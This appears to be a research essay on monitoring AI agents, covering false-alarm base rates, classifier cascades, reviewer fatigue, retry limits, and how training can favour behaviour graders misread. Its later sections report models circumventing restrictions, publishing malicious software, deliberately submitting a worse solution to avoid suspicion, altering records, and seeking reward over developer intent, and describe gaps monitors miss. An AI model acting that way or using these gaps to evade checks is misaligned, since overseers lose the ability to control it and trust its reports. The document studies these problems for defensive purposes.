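The published tests mostly use steps that look somewhat suspicious, so it is hard to tell how much of a monitor's success comes from combining evidence across steps. A better test would pair each harmful run with a harmless one made of the same steps, so that a monitor reading one step at a time could only guess. Gu and colleagues ran a similar test with 327 pairs of safe and unsafe runs on the same tasks. The smaller StepSafe model classified both runs correctly in 75.5% of pairs, compared with 36.4% for the model it was trained from.

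Payments would allow a stricter version of the test. Under a limit of €10,000 per payee, three payments of €4,000 to one firm and three to different firms can look identical step by step and differ only in the total for each payee. The last chance to prevent a breach is also clear, because it comes just before the payment that takes a payee's total over the limit. Researchers could run the same pairs within one session, then over several sessions, then over several accounts, and measure how many breaches the monitor still stops at the same false-positive rate.

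Only the providers can find out how well a cross-session monitor works on real traffic. They would need to run test attacks alongside normal use, since an attack that nobody detected doesn't appear in their statistics. They could then publish how many of those attacks only the cross-session monitor caught, and how many innocent customers it flagged.

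## How many false alarms can a monitor afford?

Any monitor that flags innocent customers or blocks harmless actions needs a limit on how often it does so. Auto mode wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, but dangerous actions are so rare that most of the actions it blocks are probably harmless. How much that matters depends on what happens after a block, and the four views rest on different assumptions about that.

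### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who get a wrong result far outnumber the sick. Most people forget to allow for how rare the disease is, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

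Bayes' rule gives the general result. Let $p$ be the share of actions that are dangerous, $d$ the share of dangerous actions that the monitor flags, and $f$ its false-positive rate. The share of flags that are right is

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Axelsson considered a small office network with 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. A monitor that catches both still needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real. Research on control rooms in power stations and paper mills suggested to Axelsson that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

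### The same calculation for auto mode

The calculations below assume that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. They use Anthropic's published error rates, but Anthropic did not report the results.

The full pipeline catches about 8 of the 10 dangerous actions and wrongly blocks about 40 harmless ones, so about 17% of its blocks are correct. The fast stage alone would catch about 9 and wrongly block about 850, so only about 1% of its blocks would be correct. The reasoning stage therefore clears about 810 false alarms but also releases about one dangerous action.

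The result depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are:

| Dangerous actions per 10,000 | Blocks that are right, fast stage alone | Blocks that are right, both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 17% |
| 100 | 10% | 68% |

The share of blocks that are correct depends much less on the miss rate than on the false-positive rate. Anthropic's 52 test cases are consistent with a miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%. Across that range, the share of correct blocks varies only between 15% and 19%, although the number of dangerous actions that get through more than triples. Eliminating misses entirely would raise the share to only 20%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 29%. This is Axelsson's main point, that false alarms limit a detector more than missed attacks do.

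The reasoning stage releases about 11% of flagged dangerous actions, but this estimate is even less certain, with an interval of roughly 5% to 23%. The fast stage's published miss rate of 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

The miss rate also varies with the kind of danger. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the target or the level of risk unclear, and auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Anthropic commissioned a test in which all 720 attempts to hijack an agent through planted text failed against three of its recent models running auto mode. The agents may have ignored the planted text themselves, so this test doesn't measure the classifier alone.

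### What a wrong block costs

Axelsson assumed that a security officer has to investigate every alarm. In auto mode, the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way, so 40 wrong blocks may lead to only 40 retries. If each wrong block ended the run instead, an agent that needed 200 reviewed calls would finish only 45% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

Which version of auto mode is better depends on how much harm a wrong block does. With 10 dangerous actions in 10,000, using the fast stage alone would stop about one more dangerous action and wrongly block about 810 more harmless ones. The fast stage is worth using alone only if one miss does more harm than about 780 wrong blocks. That seems plausible if the miss could destroy a production database and a wrong block uses a few seconds of computing. If a person has to spend a minute on each wrong block, 780 of them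 take 13 hours.

Much of the disagreement between the four views is about these drawbacks. People who favour better classifiers tend to compare auto mode with no monitor at all, or with a user who clicks "approve" out of habit, so they see a 17% miss rate as progress. Formal rules make the same mistake every time, so retrying seldom helps. Kekatos and colleagues, whose rules fired on 29.3% of harmless runs, consider them suitable for choosing what a person should review but not for blocking.

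Engineers who limit what an agent can do give up some functions from the start. In return, an action their checks misjudge can do less damage, so they can tolerate more misses. Researchers who stress that monitors are incomplete worry that attackers will find one gap and use it repeatedly, so a low average miss rate does little to reassure them.

### A threshold for each kind of harm

A monitor doesn't need the same threshold for every action. Suppose it estimates a probability $q$ that an action is dangerous, and a miss costs as much as $c$ false alarms. Blocking is cheaper on average when

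$$q\,c \ge 1-q, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q \ge \frac{1}{1+c}$$

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) sets $c$ at 5 for actions that needed approval and 50 for actions that should never run, which gives thresholds of about 17% and 2%. An invoice assistant could use the 17% threshold for calendar changes and the 2% threshold for payments to a new payee.

Under these costs, the best policy depends on how common dangerous actions are. On Turan's 125 test actions, two-thirds of which were dangerous, the best policy was to send nearly everything to a person. When only 10 in 10,000 actions are dangerous, auto mode's full pipeline does much better than its fast stage alone, because 50 is far below 780. An operator who tunes a monitor on a test set full of attacks will probably make it too strict for ordinary work.

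The method also needs reliable probabilities. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) used a language model to label tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting, and simulated a ban on each category. The model let through 14% of the tools that a ban should have stopped. Sending its low-confidence labels to a person reduced this to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The model was confident in the remaining wrong labels, so asking a person only in doubtful cases can't catch them.

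### What a cascade saves

If the cheap first check in a cascade costs $c_1$, the expensive second one costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost per item is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

The figures that Cunningham and colleagues give for their Constitutional Classifiers, which guard a chat model, fit this well. In an earlier cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the first classifier accounted for 77% of that. Their final system replaced the first classifier with a probe that used almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, which reduced the total to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure.

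Like auto mode's reasoning stage, a person added as the last stage can't catch dangerous actions that earlier stages missed, but can let through ones that those stages flagged. In practice, people let through a lot of flagged actions.

### People who read the alarms

Security teams have struggled with too many alerts for years. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, review 119 publications on the subject, with remedies that include filtering alerts, ranking them and combining related ones. Combining alerts should suit agent monitors, because several blocks in one run often concern the same decision.

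Data on professional staff who review alerts from agent monitors is scarce, but Yan's experiment tested a similar task. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. For one group, a language model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreaches. Although 70% of these alarms were right, far above auto mode's 17%, participants in this group approved 46% of the overreaches. Those who decided on all 18 actions approved 40% of them, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

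So accurate alarms alone didn't make people careful. Some approvals may have been reasonable, since 84% of the group with the automated reviewer let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. No real money or data was at stake. But 43% of that group also let the assistant read private messages that the task didn't require.

Turan simulated what happens when alarms tire the reviewer. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to 20%. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. Turan acknowledges that more review can be less safe here as a direct result of the assumed fatigue. Real reviewers may also be much less reliable from the start, as the testers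 in Anthropic's August experiment were.

A user's approval is also poor evidence that an alarm was false. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving. If developers treat every overridden alarm as false, they will mislabel some correct alarms and might loosen the monitor as a result.

### Giving the monitor more to go on

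Moving a threshold trades misses for false alarms, but better information can reduce both. Approval requests often show a command without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request contained too little information to judge.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests Caper, a system that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. The command runs in a sandbox without network access, and Caper gives a language model a short report of what the command read, changed or tried to send. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

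The researchers hid harmful code inside the tools for 102 tasks and paired each with a harmless version that had the same request and command. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems, and Caper blocked one of the 102 harmless tasks. Monitors that read only text tended to block both tasks in a pair. Having a language model only predict the command's effects reduced harm but not false blocking.

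This works for commands whose effects stay inside the sandbox. Restoring a snapshot can't undo a bank transfer, so an invoice assistant would need the bank to provide a way to preview payments.

### Rates that count different things

Caper's 1.0% looks worse than auto mode's 0.4%, but the two figures measure different things, as do most published rates:

| System | Published figure | What it counts |
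|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.4% | Harmless tool calls that it blocks |
| Caper | 1.0% | Harmless tasks in which it blocks the essential command at least once |
| Kekatos and colleagues' rules | 29.3% | Harmless runs in which at least one rule fires |
| Cursor's reviewer | about 4% | Reviewed actions that it blocks, rightly or wrongly |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | 7 of 720 | Requests to leave the sandbox that it refuses, rightly or wrongly |
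| Final Constitutional Classifiers | 0.05% | Chat queries that it refuses, rightly or wrongly |

The choice of denominator can change a rate a great deal. OpenAI's seven refusals are 1% of the requests its reviewer read but only 0.07% of the 10,000 actions in the sample. Rates per call also differ from rates per run. If auto mode's errors are independent, it would wrongly block at least one call in about 29% of harmless runs with 87 reviewed calls. Kekatos and colleagues' rules raise false alarms in the same share of harmless runs. Those AgentDojo runs are much shorter, so the rules probably raise far more false alarms per call, but we can't tell that from the two percentages alone.

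Comparisons within one study are safer, such as those between auto mode's two stages or between Caper and its rivals on the same 102 pairs.

### Finding an acceptable threshold

An operator could choose a threshold for its own agents by randomly assigning sessions to several thresholds. For each one, it would record the damage from actions that got through, the time lost to wrong blocks, and the tasks left unfinished. It would then choose the threshold with the least total harm. A company whose agents move money would probably choose a different threshold from one whose agents edit drafts, so developers should publish results for a range of thresholds.

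This takes a lot of data to measure because dangerous actions are rare. If auditors read 10,000 randomly chosen actions, they might find about 10 dangerous ones, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per 10,000. Measuring a 17% miss rate to within two percentage points takes about 1,350 dangerous actions, 26 times as many as Anthropic had. To get enough, the operator would have to add realistic test actions that can't do damage. The operator would also have to audit a random sample of both allowed and blocked actions to check how common real dangerous actions are.

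If people review the alarms, the trial should also vary how many alarms they receive and what share are real (for example, 2%, 17% and 50%), and measure how many dangerous actions the reviewers stop. Axelsson asked in 2000 what share of false alarms a security officer would tolerate, and the answer for agent monitors is still unknown.

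## Do agents find the gaps without being told to?

The calculations for auto mode assumed 10 dangerous actions in every 10,000, whatever the monitor did. That assumption fails if the agent reacts to the monitor. Suppose the invoice assistant tries to pay invoice 204 before the manager has approved it, and the monitor blocks the transfer. The invoice is still unpaid, so the assistant tries the accounting package's "settle" function, which the labeller doesn't recognise as a payment.

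The agent may have paid through "settle" only because the first way failed. It may also have learned in training that payments through "settle" score well, because the grader (the program that scores its work) misreads them too. Or it may have worked out that the monitor misses "settle" and chosen it for that reason. The trace could be identical in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Limiting retries helps in the first case and better grading helps in the second, while the third needs a monitor that still works when an agent is deliberately trying to avoid detection.

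### When the first way fails

Persistence is the best documented of the three. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
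- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier in the year. It notified the agencies, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Sizov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian-language *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents* that Anthropic also conceded that its alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

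Two of the four look like the labelling failures described earlier. A shortened link leads to the same page under a different address, so a limit that checks only the address as written can miss it. The label "form submitted" covers both a harmless search and the submission reported in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide.

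How often this happens depends heavily on the setting. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. That could still mean up to 100 cases per million outputs, not counting any the monitoring missed. The model also doesn't encounter a restriction in most outputs, so the rate among those where it does must be higher.

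The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise's scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. An exercise like this rewards getting past obstacles, so that rate is a poor estimate of how often an office assistant would exceed its scope.

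### What a retry is worth

If a monitor misses a harmful action with probability $q$ and each try is independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries gets through is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a monitor misses 5% of attempts and the misses are independent, an agent has a 14% chance of getting at least one attempt through in three tries and a 64% chance in 20. At the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode on overeager actions, the chances are 43% and 98%. This is why auto mode limits refusals to three in a row and 20 in total. The total limit matters because ordinary work between attempts resets the count of consecutive refusals.

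Real tries are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Suppose the 5% miss rate means that the monitor always misses one in 20 kinds of harmful action and always catches the rest. An agent that repeats the same action then has a 5% chance of success, however often it tries.

An agent that is refused and told why will usually try something different. If each refusal raised the chance that the monitor misses the next attempt by one percentage point, from 5% on the first try to 24% on the twentieth, the agent would have a 96% chance of getting through at least once in 20 tries. In three tries, it would have a 17% chance, only slightly more than the 14% it would have if the chance of a miss stayed at 5%. A low limit on the number of tries therefore protects an operator even when nobody knows how quickly the agent adapts.

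A low limit also stops some honest runs. Three false alarms in a row would almost never happen by chance at auto mode's 0.4% rate. However, a monitor that wrongly flags a legitimate payment will probably flag the second and third attempts too. In that case, asking the user is the right outcome.

### How training selects for misread behaviour

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. If the score depends on a label, training favours harmful behaviour that the label misses.

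A simplified example shows how. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks. In 900 it works honestly and completes 60% of them. In the other 100 it takes a harmful shortcut that always completes the task. The grader's labeller recognises 95 of the shortcuts and misreads five as honest work. The developer discards every run that failed or that the labeller flagged, then trains the model to produce the remaining kinds of run in the proportions in which they survived. Repeating this gives:

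| Rounds of training | Honest runs | Shortcuts the labeller recognises | Shortcuts it misreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 99.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 52.1% | 0% | 47.9% |

The first round cuts harmful runs from 10% to 0.9% of the total. After that, the labeller flags nothing, while harmful runs climb to almost half. Its false-negative rate has risen from 5% to 100%, although the labeller hasn't changed. No run in the example involves an intention to deceive.

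In general, if $m_k$ and $h_k$ are the shares of misread shortcuts and honest runs after $k$ rounds, and $r_m$ and $r_h$ are the rates at which they earn a reward, then

$$\frac{m_k}{h_k} = \frac{m_0}{h_0}\left(\frac{r_m}{r_h}\right)^k$$

The example holds honest success at 60%, but real training also makes a model better at honest work. Once $r_h$ equals $r_m$, the shortcut stops becoming more common. If a task can't be completed honestly, $r_h$ is zero and only shortcuts remain after the first round. This fits the finding in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that training tasks which allow cheating, or can't be solved without it, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour.

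In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, partly because the model had learned to pile on disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. During a month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as exploitable scoring and broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes misread correct flags as false positives and dismissed them, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

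To see what happens without such checks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the trained model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations it ran for comparison. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce the behaviour, but 80 hand-picked bad environments are very different from a normal training mix.

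A monitor on a finished product creates pressure to evade it only if its outputs are used in training. That could happen if a company counted every blocked action as a failure and trained the next model to avoid failures. When Anthropic added a new classifier to its training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

### Learning to please the grader

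A model might learn to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward, which is more general than learning one shortcut. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended. The paper counts a monitor in everyday use as a grader, so a reward-seeking agent might also choose actions it expects a monitor to pass.

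The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and the developer or users prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on a set with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

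Write $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ for how often a copy shows behaviour $f$ when it has learned that the grader wants $f$ and the developer doesn't. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The two preferences had to conflict, because when the documents described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the others shared it.

In one test, a model has promised to be honest but can complete its task only by breaking the promise. Researchers ran it on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewards completion, and 9% after learning that the grader rewards honesty, a gap of 78 points. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 points. Before reading any documents, the late version broke the promise at close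 to the 87% rate, as if it already expected the grader to reward completion.

The same trend appeared in trivial matters of coding style, but it was weaker, averaged over 14 coding tests. Deliberately training models to cheat also increased reward-seeking. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points.

These o3 versions had no safety training, so the results don't describe the product OpenAI released. The tests mainly cover coding, and the trend is stronger in some than in others. In some tests, the models seldom recalled what the documents had taught them. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that the documents favoured one party in a way they overlooked. Still, a rise within one training run is better evidence that training was the cause than a comparison between different models.

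*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the trend to continue. Its mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If a developer spreads 1,000 training updates over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets about 10 updates, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can benefit from all 1,000.

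In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can likewise make reward-seeking dominant, even if it starts out very rare. Both results depend on simplifying assumptions and can't show how close any current model is to that point. If they are right, developers face a tradeoff, because adding varied tasks is also a standard way to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks.

### Trying not to be caught

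*Red-Teaming Auto Mode* (Remedios and colleagues, October 2026) found that production monitors failed to block over 55% of an adversarial agent's attacks in an experimental setting. The attacks were part of the experiment's design, so the result measures how robust the monitors are against such an agent but can't show how often an agent would work against them unprompted.

The evidence on what agents do unprompted is mixed. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight or conceal evidence, and no goal beyond the assigned task. It had searched about 481 million transcripts for internet access and found no other case as severe.

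In the most serious incident, however, the agent did find a gap. Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with a public software repository. After several failures, it found an email provider that the repository's blocklist didn't cover, and it later published malicious software in the repository. It had been told to carry out an attack, so the incident shows persistence in a harmful task more than an inclination to start one.

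Mythos 5 also misled a monitor, apparently without trying to. Anthropic later ran its monitors over the three incidents it had studied in depth, and a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning missed this case. The model had repeatedly written that everything was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. Auto mode's classifiers, which never read an agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents.

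Other evidence is less reassuring. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's testing in which a Claude Mythos model obtained a task's answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic has also published case studies of agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. These cases show that models can conceal what they do, but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

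### What would separate persistence from avoidance

These findings support two opposing views. The more optimistic view is that agents find gaps because they persist at a task and take any route that works. If so, better training should reduce the problem, and there is some sign that it does. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that the newer models took such action only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true.

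The more pessimistic view is that training is teaching models to track whoever is judging them, and that the lack of observed evasion proves little because monitors don't flag successful evasion. The o3 results support this view. The falling rates of bad behaviour don't refute it, since a model that is good at recognising tests would also show lower rates.

For now, the optimistic view fits the published incidents better, since most involve agents that made little effort to hide their actions. The pessimistic view is mainly a prediction about models with more training, and the o3 trend is a reason to test it before those models arrive.

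A direct test would change only what an agent believes about the monitor. For example, the invoice assistant could have two equally easy ways to make a payment that the manager hasn't approved. The monitor would have to record suspicious payments for later review without blocking them. If it blocked them, even an assistant that was only trying to get the invoice paid would choose the method the monitor misses, because that payment would go through.

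Researchers could then use the method of Højmark and colleagues to teach one copy of the assistant that the monitor overlooks the first payment method, and another that it overlooks the second. If the assistant is merely persistent, both copies should choose between the payment methods in the same way. If each copy favors the one it was taught is overlooked, the assistant is avoiding detection. The researchers should count payments from the bank's ledger, since the monitor's records would omit the ones it missed.

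Teaching the belief through training matters because models can recognise a test when the prompt describes the conflict. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 recognised such a test and sided with the user. Repeating the experiment at several stages of training would also show whether avoidance grows with more training, as reward-seeking did in o3.
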